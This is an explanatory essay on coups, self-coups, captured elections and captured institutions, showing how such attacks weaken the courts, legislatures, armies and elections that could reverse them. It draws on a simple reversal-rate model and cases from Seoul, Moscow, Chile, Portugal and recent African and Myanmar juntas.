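# Coups, captured elections and captured institutions: political attacks whose damage entrenches itself

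## What it means for damage to entrench itself

Political attacks are attempts to take or keep control of a state by breaking the rules that decide who governs it, or by bending those rules until they no longer decide it. For example, soldiers may arrest a president, a president may close parliament, or a ruling party may rewrite the election law until it can hardly lose. Some attempts collapse within days, but the effects of others last for decades, partly because a successful attack tends to damage the courts, elections and armed forces that would have reversed it.

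An administrator who discovers a hacker in a company's network usually still controls the network, and can expel the hacker, wipe the infected machines and restore the files from a backup. Damage to the files doesn't take away the administrator's authority to repair them. But when a government unlawfully fills a constitutional court with loyalists, the authority to annul those appointments belongs to the same court. A citizen may still file a petition, but the judges who rule on it owe their seats to the appointments it challenges.

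The damage from these attacks is self-entrenching, meaning that it weakens or removes its own remedies, the bodies and processes that could undo a seizure of power, so reversal becomes less likely over time. This matters for placing attacks on a recoverability spectrum, which orders them by how fully and how quickly the damage can be undone, and by whom. People who plan for the misuse of advanced AI have to make this ranking, because help with a coup calls for more caution than help with a network intrusion if the coup is much harder to repair.

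### Four kinds of attack

A *coup* is an illegal and overt attempt, successful or not, by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. Some scholars use the word more broadly, so their figures should be read with care. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts any forced removal of an authoritarian leader by regime insiders, whether or not they are soldiers. His count includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the military officers' removal of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. By that definition, coups removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit is clear.

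A *self-coup* (in Spanish, *autogolpe*) is a seizure of unlawful powers, or an unlawful extension of office, by a leader who already holds office. Such a leader already controls the treasury, the police and the chain of command, which coup plotters have to win. In *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, Zhu (2024) found that leaders who entered by coup ran a significantly higher risk of removal than leaders who carried out self-coups. The paper used a Cox model, a statistical method for comparing how soon an event happens to different groups. The self-coup itself may not explain the gap, because a leader strong enough to override a term limit was probably hard to remove already.

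In a *captured election*, people still vote, but the incumbent's side has arranged the rules, the candidates or the count so that the incumbent is very unlikely to lose office. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, list the usual tools: censoring and harassing the media, restricting parties and civil society, and undermining the independence of the bodies that run elections. They argue that rulers learned to prefer these tools because openly stolen elections had led to mass protests and because foreign governments often punish leaders who ignore a result.

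A *captured institution* is a court, commission, prosecutor's office or public broadcaster that serves the rulers it exists to check. Its building, budget and legal powers may stay the same. Rulers can often capture an institution through steps that are each lawful, such as lowering a retirement age or adding seats, so it is difficult to say exactly when the capture happened.

Lührmann and Lindberg use *autocratization* to mean any substantial decline in a country's democratic institutions, whether sudden, as in a coup, or gradual. The term also applies to countries that were never democracies.

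### What could undo a seizure

A constitutional state has several remedies, some written into its laws and some not.

- Courts can annul an unlawful decree, appointment or election. Mali's Constitutional Court invalidated the country's badly run parliamentary elections of 1997 and ordered new ones.
- A legislature can dismiss the executive, withhold money or refuse to prolong an emergency.
- Voters can replace the government at the next election.
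- Soldiers, police and civil servants can refuse orders. In Romania in December 1989 the army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest.
- Members of the ruling group can depose their own leader.
- Crowds can make a country ungovernable.
- Foreign states can impose sanctions or send troops. When President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept defeat in the 2016 election, neighbouring countries intervened militarily and forced him into exile.

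Prosecutors and journalists help courts and voters reverse the damage, although they don't reverse it themselves. Prosecutors bring cases to court, and journalists tell voters what the government did.

The remedies also lean on one another. A judgment restores nobody to office unless police officers carry it out, and James Madison worried for that reason that constitutional rights might amount to mere "parchment barriers". An attacker can therefore disable a remedy without touching it, by removing the people who would have acted on its decisions. The four kinds of attack start in different places:

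| Attack | Remedies it disables first | Remedies often left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Loyal troops and police; then, by decree, parliament and the next election | Rival officers, crowds, foreign states |
| Self-coup | Parliament and the courts | Officers who refuse orders, the leader's allies, crowds, foreign states |
| Captured election | The ballot, by way of the election commission, the press and opposition parties | Courts still independent, crowds, foreign states |
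| Captured institution | The one check that the institution supplied | Elections, parliament, institutions not yet captured |

Of the three kinds of attack, capturing an institution most often prepares the way for another, though it looks the mildest because it leaves the most intact. A government with a friendly constitutional court can write an unfair election law and expect it to survive review. *How democracies prevail* (2021), a statistical study of democracies since 1900, gives some support to the idea that courts are unusually important. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a lower chance that autocratization would begin and, once it had begun, a better chance of stopping it before democracy broke down. Wealth was associated only with the lower chance of it beginning. These are correlations, and part of the association could run the other way, because courts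 may have stayed strong in countries whose rulers were too weak to break them.

### Three questions inside one word

People who call a political attack "irreversible" may mean that nobody can restore what it destroyed, that nobody who could reverse it is left, or that reversal would take too long to matter. In practice, one of these claims can be true when the others are false.

Some losses remain after the attack that caused them has been reversed. If a junta shoots two hundred protesters and falls the following week, the constitution is restored at once, but the protesters are still dead. The Gambia suffered a smaller loss of this kind. Troops from neighbouring countries enforced the election result within weeks, but according to the New York Times, a plane full of riches followed Jammeh into exile. Hackers also cause such losses, because a thief can keep copies of stolen files after the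 company has cleaned its network.

A bloodless court capture is the opposite case. Almost all of its damage can be repaired in principle. A later parliament could reopen the judgments, compensate the litigants and reinstate the dismissed judges. But there may be nobody with both the authority and the power to begin. Self-entrenchment concerns whether remedies survive, and the network administrator's situation differs most from that of the citizen with a petition in this respect.

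How long reversal takes also matters. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century before he retired in 2008, and for a Cuban who was thirty at the start, it made little difference whether reversal was impossible or just had not happened yet. Long delays also make repairable losses permanent, because dismissed judges die, exiles raise children abroad, records disappear, and young officials learn only the new rules.

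*Reversal* here means that control of the state returns to a lawful process that the people who seized the state do not control. It does not require full redress for every victim. Replacing one dictator with another from the same circle, as happened in Moscow in 1964, does not count.

### A model of the reversal rate

The formula below makes it easier to distinguish permanence from duration. It is an illustration that uses round numbers, not data from real regimes.

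Let h(t) be the *reversal rate*, the chance per year that someone undoes a seizure still in force after t years:

h(t) = a·e^(−kt) + c

The letter a stands for the extra rate at the start, when judges, officers and voters can still act. The letter k is the speed of entrenchment, that is, how fast the ruler disables them. The letter c is a floor set by the remedies that the ruler cannot remove: his own death, splits among his allies, and foreign force. Adding up the rate over T years gives the chance that the seizure is still in force at the end of them:

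S(T) = exp(−(a/k)·(1 − e^(−kT)) − c·T)

If the reversal rate, a, starts at 0.2 a year, a seizure of power has roughly one chance in five of being reversed in the first year. Entrenchment then lowers the rate exponentially, at a speed k. If the ruler entrenches nothing, k is zero, the rate stays at 0.2, and the seizure has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting fifty years. If the rate can keep falling toward zero, the chance that nobody ever reverses the seizure is e^(−a/k), which is 14% when k is 0.1 and 61% when k is 0.4.

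| Speed of entrenchment (k) | Floor (c) | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 28% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 23% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 50% | 22% | 0% |

If the yearly chance of reversal has a floor of 0.02, or one in fifty, reversal is eventually certain at either speed of entrenchment. The chance of the seizure lasting fifty years drops to about 5% for the slower ruler and 22% for the faster one. Any floor above zero makes reversal eventually certain, so *lock-in*, a state of affairs that its holders can preserve indefinitely against later attempts to change it, requires a floor of zero. With a floor of zero, a seizure may last forever, and faster entrenchment makes this more likely.

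Lowering the floor can matter enormously even if it stays above zero, because reversal may then come too late to help anyone alive. If the floor falls from 0.02 to 0.002 and k stays at 0.4, reversal is still certain eventually, but 55% of seizures last at least fifty years. Once the early remedies are gone, the average further wait is about five centuries.

The speed of entrenchment matters most to people deciding when to resist. After five years, the extra rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.12 if k is 0.1, and to 0.03 if k is 0.4. If opponents of a fast entrencher wait for the next scheduled election, most of their chance may pass before then.

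Unlike the smooth curve, actual risk can rise again late in a reign, when the ruler falls ill or the allies start to quarrel over the succession. It is also hard to infer k from historical records. Political scientists have long observed that leaders who have held office longer face less risk of losing it in any given year. Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik, 2003) shows how it can also arise without entrenchment.

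In the model, a dictator depends on a small group of "kingmakers", represented as exporters, and spends money each period to keep them content. This takes more money when export prices fall. If prices fall far enough, the dictator stops paying and the kingmakers stage a coup. More talented dictators can afford to keep paying through worse slumps. If an observer knows the worst slump a dictator has survived, the dictator's years in office add no information about the chance of a coup. If the observer doesn't know this, a longer tenure indicates a lower chance of a coup, because less talented dictators have already fallen.

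This effect can be large. Suppose half of all rulers face a constant reversal rate of 0.38 and half a constant rate of 0.02, so that no individual ruler ever becomes safer. The average rate among those still in power begins at 0.2 and falls to about 0.03 within ten years. A researcher who fitted the formula above to those rulers would wrongly report rapid entrenchment. Evidence of entrenchment has to show that a remedy has lost strength, for example because a ruler replaced judges, disbanded units or handed a commission to a loyalist.

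### How the disabling works

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) examines how officeholders make their victories "stay won". It defines entrenchment, at its most general, as making political change harder than it otherwise would be. A law can last without being entrenched. Laws against homicide, for example, have lasted because people still want them.

Calling an arrangement entrenched requires a baseline for how hard it is to change. One baseline is how hard change would be under a process that tracked majority opinion better. Another is how hard the arrangement was to create. The second suits political attacks well. For example, a party might take office with 51% of the vote and then change the rules so that 51% is no longer enough to remove it.

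Courts and legal scholars mostly watch for formal entrenchment, meaning changes to the legal rules on voting, lawmaking or constitutional amendment. Levinson and Sachs argue that functional entrenchment, which leaves those rules alone, works just as well. In an example they borrow from Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park permanently but may not pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the park's concrete paths with gravel. A later majority could still legally let bicycles back in, but it would have to pay for new paths.

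Politicians who entrench their power without changing election rules do it mainly by strengthening allies and weakening opponents. From the late 1930s the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, sent organisers into the South, where poll taxes and the exclusion of Black voters kept the electorate small and conservative Democrats in power. The unions registered voters and paid their poll taxes. In Huntsville, Alabama, which had about 13,500 people, they paid the tax for four thousand workers, and the conservative incumbent lost. Southern legislatures turned to laws restricting unions. These laws did not mention voting, but they targeted the organisations whose voter registration had threatened the people in power.

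Officeholders can also change who belongs to the political community, for instance through immigration law or the admission of new states. Or they can move a decision to a court or agency that their allies control. An autocrat can use blunter versions of each method. Levinson and Sachs remark that a dictator may imprison or shoot opponents instead of taking away their vote.

Their definition does not fit political attacks perfectly. They take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences were formed, so their concept would exclude a captured broadcaster that persuades people to support the government. Under the definitions used here, that broadcaster does damage because it makes elections less effective as a remedy. They also end by doubting that entrenchment has clear boundaries, since constitutions entrench things deliberately and most people are glad of it. Self-entrenching damage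 is a narrower concept, covering only attacks that last because they injure the bodies that would have reversed them.

Legal accounts cover less of why people who still have the power to remove a ruler might not use it, a question game theorists have studied directly. The review *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) starts from the absence of independent high courts under dictatorship. Without such courts, nobody can make a binding promise, including a promise not to betray fellow plotters afterwards.

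They illustrate the point with a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Each member of a ruling group has some quantity of power. Any subgroup that outweighs the rest can eliminate them, and whoever remains at the end shares the spoils. A pair is unstable because the stronger member will eliminate the weaker. A trio with powers 3, 4 and 5 is stable. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he would be eliminated next. If a member with power 10 joins, the trio, with a combined power of 12, eliminates him. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the Politburo's elimination of the security chief Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death.

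If a fifth member with power 20, representing Stalin, joins the group, it is stable again. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him. But the member with power 10 can see that the remaining three would then remove him as well, and those three are too weak to remove the strongest member without his help. The strongest member therefore stays. An outside observer listing the surviving remedies would include his four colleagues, but would be wrong to expect them to act.

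Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) applied this reasoning to constitutions. In their model, as Gehlbach and colleagues describe it, the people in charge choose both today's policy and who will decide tomorrow's. They may reject a constitution that would serve them better if they expect it to lead to one that would serve them worse. A constitution can therefore be stable even though the people in charge would prefer a different one. This explains how a junta might refuse to restore parliament, even if doing so would end costly sanctions, because a restored parliament might later vote to put the generals on trial.

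*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) addresses the change over time that k represents. A dictator normally starts out dependent on allies, and only their threat to depose him stops him from taking their share of power. Svolik's later book explains why the threat can fail. Much of what a dictator does is secret, and a rebellion may not succeed, so the allies hesitate when they see, or partly see, a small grab for power. If he gets away with it, he is stronger the next time. After several successes he may go from being a "contested" autocrat to an "established" one, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten.

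Svolik thinks this outcome is possible but unlikely, since most dictators never gain enough power to reach it. Those who do tend to leave office for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

If Svolik is right, a ruler can sometimes remove splits among allies as a remedy, and for an established autocrat the floor shrinks to uprising, foreign force and death. Other work suggests that no ruler removes the danger completely. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write that no dictator is inherently secure in office. Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which a dictator's defences are only as good as his lieutenants' loyalty, and others in which repression makes protest rarer but more informative, because people who march despite the danger reveal how strongly they oppose the regime. They also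 cite research on how a government that relies on soldiers to put down crowds gives those soldiers the means to demand concessions and to overthrow it.

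## Coups: the first days and the years after

Most of the soldiers a coup depends on take no part in planning it, because plotters have to work in secret and so recruit only a few officers. Once the coup begins, the plotters rely on commanders who first hear of it by telephone or on the radio. What those commanders do in the next few hours usually determines whether the coup succeeds.

### Joining the winning side

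Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's many coups, describes a coup in *Seizing Power* (2014) as a coordination problem, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. In his account, most officers care less about whether they like the government than about avoiding a fight inside their own army and not ending up with the losers, who may face prison or a firing squad. He argues against treating a coup as a vote among officers, because they often defend governments they dislike, or as a battle, because small forces have beaten much larger ones.

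Suppose an army has ten units whose commanders all want to be with the majority. All ten will back a coup if each expects the others to back it, and all ten will stay loyal if each expects the others to stay loyal, even if their opinions of the president are the same in both cases. The choice also depends on the penalty for backing a coup that fails, F, and the penalty for opposing one that succeeds, S. A commander should join when he thinks the plotters' chance of success is above F/(F + S). If the penalties are equal, this threshold is one half. If the government shoots rebels while the plotters would only retire their opponents, so that F is three times S, he should wait until he thinks the chance is above 75%.

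Plotters therefore try to make their victory look like an accomplished fact, which is why they try to seize the broadcasting station. When a commander hears their announcement on national radio, he also knows that every other commander has heard it. Governments respond with announcements of their own. During a failed coup in Benin in December 2025, a group of soldiers announced that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, while his entourage said that he was safe and that the army was regaining control, according to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*.

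High rank helps coup leaders because generals can call a meeting and settle expectations before anyone acts. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. Singh found that attempts from the top of the army succeed most often and attempts from the lowest ranks least often.

His account is hard to test, since nobody recorded what commanders expected at the time, and an officer who joined the winners has reason to say later that the result had looked certain. But it explains why delay favours whoever seems to be in charge. An officer who resists in the first hour may find others doing the same, while one who waits a month would probably be acting alone.

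### What counts as success

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Powell and Thyne, provides the standard list of coups and the definition used here. They merged fourteen earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They dropped plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They also dropped rebel offensives, mass protests, foreign invasions and 52 self-coups.

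Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". They considered asking whether the plotters had installed a government of their own choosing, but some plotters want only to remove a leader. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the coup leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

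By the end of 2023 the dataset held 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful. At least four more followed. Those in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 succeeded, and those in Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026 failed, which would bring the totals to 247 successes in 495 attempts. These totals are provisional, because Powell added the Niger attempt only tentatively and announced larger updates that would bring substantial revisions.

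The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another register of coups, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% excluding conspiracies and 41% including them.

The seven-day rule matters for studying recovery because it counts every coup reversed within the first seven days as a failure. It puts a junta that held the capital for three days in the same category as a lieutenant whom guards stopped at the palace gate. Studies of what happens after successful coups therefore start on the eighth day, when the plotters' most dangerous period is over.

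A rough calculation indicates the size of that danger. If every failed attempt counted as a seizure reversed within a week, the reversal rate in that week would be about 36 a year. (A rate, unlike a probability, can exceed one.) That is 180 times the illustrative starting rate of 0.2 a year used earlier. The calculation overstates the difference, since many failed plotters never controlled anything, but even at a tenth of that rate, reversal would be far more likely in the first week than in any later one.

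### Seoul in 2024 and Moscow in 1991

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. Yoon already held office, so this was a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude.

Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and special forces landed by helicopter and broke into the building. Lawmakers climbed the fence while their staff piled furniture against the doors. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. By one in the morning, 190 members had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

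The legislature could still stop Yoon, but only if soldiers held back. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, which the troops never did. Once the Assembly voted to lift martial law, officers in the building could no longer say that they were enforcing it. They would have been using force for a president whom the constitution required to back down, with cameras broadcasting live. Removing Yoon took longer. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in June voters elected the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung.

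The Soviet plotters of August 1991 seemed to be in a much stronger position. They included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August they confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they announced that he was ill, and they sent tanks into Moscow.

The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin. Two months earlier, voters had elected him president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. He reached the republic's parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called the takeover illegal. The main state news programme showed this that evening. Television also showed the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, with trembling hands at the plotters' press conference. Singh considers these broadcasts crucial, because the plotters controlled television and still failed to convince other officers that they had won.

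Commanders began to avoid committing to either side. The KGB's assault unit did not storm the parliament building, and on 21 August the defence minister ordered the tanks out of the city. The coup failed in Moscow because officers could obey an elected government instead of the plotters, and because some refused to attack it. Gorbachev returned to his post after three days, but he never recovered his authority, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

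### From the first week to settled rule

Coup leaders who get through the first week usually start by purging the army, since it contains the people best able to remove them. They target officers who hesitated or who owe their rank to the old government. In Guinea-Bissau, where officers took power in November 2025, the purge came almost a year later. Many people suspected the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, of arranging the coup himself to avoid losing an election, which he denies. When he announced in autumn 2026 that he would return and run for president, the junta began removing people close to him from the army, the government and the civil service, as allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports.

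Purges overlap with *coup-proofing*, the measures a ruler takes to make the next coup harder. Rulers promote relatives and loyalists, rotate commanders so that none builds a following, and set intelligence services to watch one another. Many also create a guard outside the regular army. These measures make it harder for plotters to find each other and to predict what other units will do.

These precautions have drawbacks, since loyal generals may be poor at fighting wars and a guard strong enough to protect a ruler can also depose him. Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took his place. Some rulers keep a dangerous post for themselves. After Mali's defence minister died in attacks on 25 April 2026, the head of the junta, Assimi Goïta, took over the ministry by decree (Hessoun 2026, *Mali : Assimi Goïta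 réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires*).

A junta next targets the organisations that could win an election or hold mass protests. It suspends parties, arrests or exiles their leaders, and closes newspapers. Then it writes a new constitution, which can enlarge the president's powers and let the coup leader stand for election. Finally, it holds an election that he is very unlikely to lose.

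Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, arrested Aung San Suu Kyi, the elected leader, and later dissolved her party. It could rely on a constitution that already reserved a quarter of parliamentary seats for serving officers. The election of December 2025 and January 2026 took place during a civil war, under a ban on criticising the vote, and the army-backed party won more than 80% of the contested seats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Myanmar parliament elects junta chief as president*. On 3 April 2026, five years after the coup, parliament chose its leader, Min Aung Hlaing, as president by 429 of 584 votes. Four days earlier, he had named a former intelligence chief as the army's new commander. Observers regard the new commander as fiercely loyal to him, The Straits Times' *Myanmar junta chief Min Aung Hlaing elected president by pro-military Parliament* reports.

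### Chile, 1973 to 2023

Chile is a better case to study because it went through the whole sequence, including the long repair. On 11 September 1973 the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. They closed Congress within two weeks and banned the parties of the left. They suspended the other parties, then dissolved them in 1977. They also had the electoral rolls destroyed.

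The junta left the Supreme Court alone. It had little reason to interfere, because the court's president had welcomed the coup. Over the next ten years, human rights lawyers filed more than 5,000 habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to make the authorities produce a prisoner, and the courts granted about ten of them.

General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, began as one of four equals in the junta. By the end of 1974 he held the title of president, and his secret police were hunting opponents at home and abroad. In 1978 he forced out the junta's air force member, General Gustavo Leigh, who wanted a quicker return to civilian rule, and most of the air force's generals left with Leigh. The other commanders kept a vote on legislation, so Pinochet never became entirely free of them.

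In September 1980 the government held a vote on a new constitution, with no electoral roll and the parties still banned, and announced that 67% had approved it. The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years as president, after which voters would say yes or no to a single candidate chosen by the commanders.

The regime had intended this second vote to prolong its rule, but its own Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1985 that a proper electoral court must supervise it. The opposition registered voters and organised a parallel count. On 5 October 1988 about 56% voted against another term for Pinochet. That night, before the government conceded, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the "No" side appeared to have won. This was again a coordination problem, but it now worked against Pinochet, because once one commander had said publicly that he had lost, the others had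 much less reason to take risks for him.

Pinochet handed the presidency to an elected successor, Patricio Aylwin, on 11 March 1990, sixteen and a half years after the coup. The junta had softened the constitution in 1989 after talks with the opposition, and voters had approved the changes in a plebiscite that July, but many of its protections for the old regime survived:

| Provision still in force in 1990 | Effect | When it ended |
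|---|---|---|
| Nine appointed senators, and seats for life for some former presidents | Outweighed the Senate majority that voters had elected | Reform of 2005, in force from 2006 |
| No presidential power to dismiss the military commanders | Kept Pinochet at the head of the army until March 1998 | Reform of 2005 |
| National Security Council, with commanders in half the seats | Gave the military a formal means of pressing elected leaders | Reduced to an advisory body in 2005 |
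| Two-seat electoral districts | Over-represented the second-largest coalition | Law of 2015, first applied in 2017 |
| Majorities of three-fifths or two-thirds to amend the constitution | Gave the right a veto | Lowered to four-sevenths in 2022 |
| Four-sevenths majority to change laws on basic institutions | Protected laws that the junta had passed | Lowered to an absolute majority in 2023 |

Under these rules, Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in December 1989, but the nine appointed senators left it with a minority of 22 in 47. In the two-seat districts, a list had to win twice as many votes as its rival to take both seats, so in a two-way contest just over a third of the vote was enough to win one of them.

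The right could also use its extra seats to block any amendment that would have removed these rules. It agreed to abolish the appointed senators in 2005, after centre-left presidents had begun to name some of them and the seats no longer favoured the right so clearly. Chileans could choose their government again sixteen years after the coup, but they needed another fifteen to remove the unelected senators and end the commanders' immunity from dismissal.

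Chile still uses the 1980 constitution, though later amendments have changed it heavily. Voters rejected replacement drafts in 2022 and 2023. By then the constitution survived because people had a free choice and disliked the alternatives. Counting the years it has lasted, without distinguishing between 1990, 2005 and 2023, would wrongly treat this later survival as entrenchment.

### The dispute over "good coups"

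Chile's officers overthrew a democracy, but some scholars argue that coups against dictators can lead to democracy, and Portugal is their favourite example. On 25 April 1974 a movement of mostly junior officers, tired of hopeless colonial wars, overthrew a dictatorship whose origins went back to 1926. They used a banned song, broadcast on the radio, as the signal to move. Resistance collapsed within a day as crowds filled the streets of Lisbon.

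The officers promised an elected assembly within a year, and Portugal voted for one exactly a year after the coup. But rival military factions attempted further takeovers in March and November 1975, and either could have succeeded. Even in this favourable case, a Council of the Revolution made up largely of officers kept the power to judge whether laws were constitutional until parliament abolished it in 1982.

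Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued in 2014 that Portugal fits a wider pattern. In their statistics for 1950 to 2008, coups against autocracies raised the chance of democratisation. They reasoned that a coup disrupts a closed political system, and that the coup's leaders then need legitimacy and foreign aid, which elections can bring. Even a failed coup might help by showing a dictator that he is losing the army's support and should negotiate.

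Critics of this argument point to the outcomes of successful coups against dictators. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% led to democracy within two years. Between 1990 and 2015 the share rose to 40%, apparently in part because Western governments began threatening to suspend aid. But the most common result in both periods was a new dictatorship, which followed 56% of coups in the first and 50% in the second. The remaining coups replaced the leader and left the regime in place.

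Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides ask different questions. Thyne and Powell ask whether a coup makes democracy more likely than it would be without one, while their critics ask which outcome is most likely after a coup. Suppose that a dictatorship normally has a 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy, or about 4% over two years. If a coup raises the two-year chance to 40%, democracy becomes about ten times as likely, but a new dictatorship is still more likely than democracy.

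The rest comes from which cases are compared. Military dictatorships have more coups than other dictatorships, and they also democratise more often, for reasons that may have nothing to do with coups. When the critics added a control for military rule to Thyne and Powell's model, the democratising effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they compared each regime only with itself, before and after a coup. In that comparison, a coup increased the chance of a new dictatorship by 19% during the Cold War and 27% since, but had no statistically significant effect on the chance of democracy. The argument from failed coups is weaker still, because democracy followed only 6% of them.

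Including coups against democracies makes coups look more likely to lead to democracy, because democracies that fall to a coup often recover quickly, and their recovery then counts as a result of the coup. Counting elections rather than democracies similarly inflates the success rate, since it includes votes that coup leaders arrange for themselves. The results also depend on how long researchers observe each country. Mauritania counts as a success if they stop in 2007, when a civilian won the presidency, but as a failure if they stop a year later, after a general overthrew him.

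Niger's coups of 1974 and 1996 established dictatorships, while those of 1999 and 2010 led to competitive elections. The 2010 coup is especially relevant to recovery because it undid a self-coup. President Mamadou Tandja had dissolved parliament and held a referendum to give himself three more years in office. Soldiers arrested him in February 2010, oversaw free elections early in 2011 and handed power to an opposition leader. In 2023 the commander of the presidential guard overthrew that leader's elected successor and kept power for himself.

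On this evidence, a coup can work as a last resort, but not reliably. The people who carry it out decide whether to give power back, and by then they have usually removed anyone who could force them to. The critics also found that repression rises when a coup replaces one dictatorship with another, so such a coup can leave citizens worse off than before.

### What became of the coups since 2020

Modern Ghana lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025. It leaves out Chad, where the army installed Mahamat Déby in April 2021 after rebels killed his father, President Idriss Déby. Under the constitution, the speaker of parliament should have taken interim power. Adding Chad and Myanmar brings the total to twelve coups in ten countries.

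| Country | Seizure | Who took power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | Assimi Goïta | Law of July 2025: five-year mandate, renewable without election |
| Myanmar | February 2021 | Min Aung Hlaing | Parliament elected him president in April 2026 |
| Chad | April 2021 | Mahamat Déby | Won a presidential election in May 2024, officially with 61% |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Mamadi Doumbouya | Won a presidential election in December 2025, officially with about 87% |
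| Sudan | October 2021 | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | No vote; civil war since April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022, September 2022 | Paul-Henri Damiba, then Ibrahim Traoré | Junta's decision of May 2024: five more years for Traoré |
| Niger | July 2023 | Abdourahamane Tiani | Junta's decision of March 2025: at least five more years |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Brice Oligui Nguema | Won a presidential election in April 2025 with 94.85% |
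| Madagascar | October 2025 | Michael Randrianirina | Promised elections within 18 to 24 months |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Horta N'Tam | Promised elections for December 2026, then postponed them indefinitely |

By November 2026, none of these coups had led to an election that the coup leader lost. In Chad, Guinea and Gabon, the coup leader supervised the transition and then won the election. In the three countries of the central Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the juntas did away with voting. Their leaders, Goïta, Tiani and Traoré, were all still in power on 5 November 2026, when Goïta visited the other two, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Traoré has also stopped promising a return to democracy. In April 2026 he told people in Burkina Faso to "forget" about it, allAfrica reports.

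Past juntas in the region gave up power sooner. Eurasia Review's *Africa* puts the average time from coup to election at 2.4 years, and Mali's rulers have exceeded that by more than three years. Tiani announced in 2023 that Niger would return to democracy by 2026, but abandoned the plan in 2025. The sample is too recent to show how long such rulers will last, because none of the ten countries has had even seven years to recover. Of post-1990 coups against dictators, 40% led to democracy within two years, but that figure gives little guidance about the present group, since most of them overthrew elected governments or earlier juntas and have already passed the two-year mark.

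One reason may be that foreign pressure has weakened. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, in January 2025 and formed their own alliance, with Russia as their main security partner. Foreign states can also support a junta that they might once have sanctioned. After the attempt to overthrow Tiani on 28 and 29 August 2026, four Su-30 fighter jets arrived in Niamey, Niger's capital. In October, the parliament of neighbouring Algeria approved sending troops to protect the two countries' shared energy and economic interests, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : Tiani rassure Goïta après le rapprochement avec l'Algérie* (2026).

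Holding the capital does not guarantee control of the rest of the country. Insurgents have imposed a fuel blockade on Mali. Myanmar's government plans to hold special elections in 2027 in 102 townships that could not vote because of fighting, according to The Pioneer's *Myanmar’s president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026). Armed opponents might yet overthrow either government, but it is uncertain whether that would return power to a lawful process.

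### Do self-coup leaders last longer?

A president who tries to overstay his term has advantages that an officer attempting a coup lacks. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), lists 83 attempts by leaders between 1945 and 2023 to stay beyond their lawful terms. Of these, 64 (77%) succeeded, compared with half of coup attempts. The list covers only extensions of office, so it would exclude a sudden seizure of emergency powers like Yoon's. It probably also misses presidents who sounded out their courts or parties about another term and quietly gave up when they met resistance.

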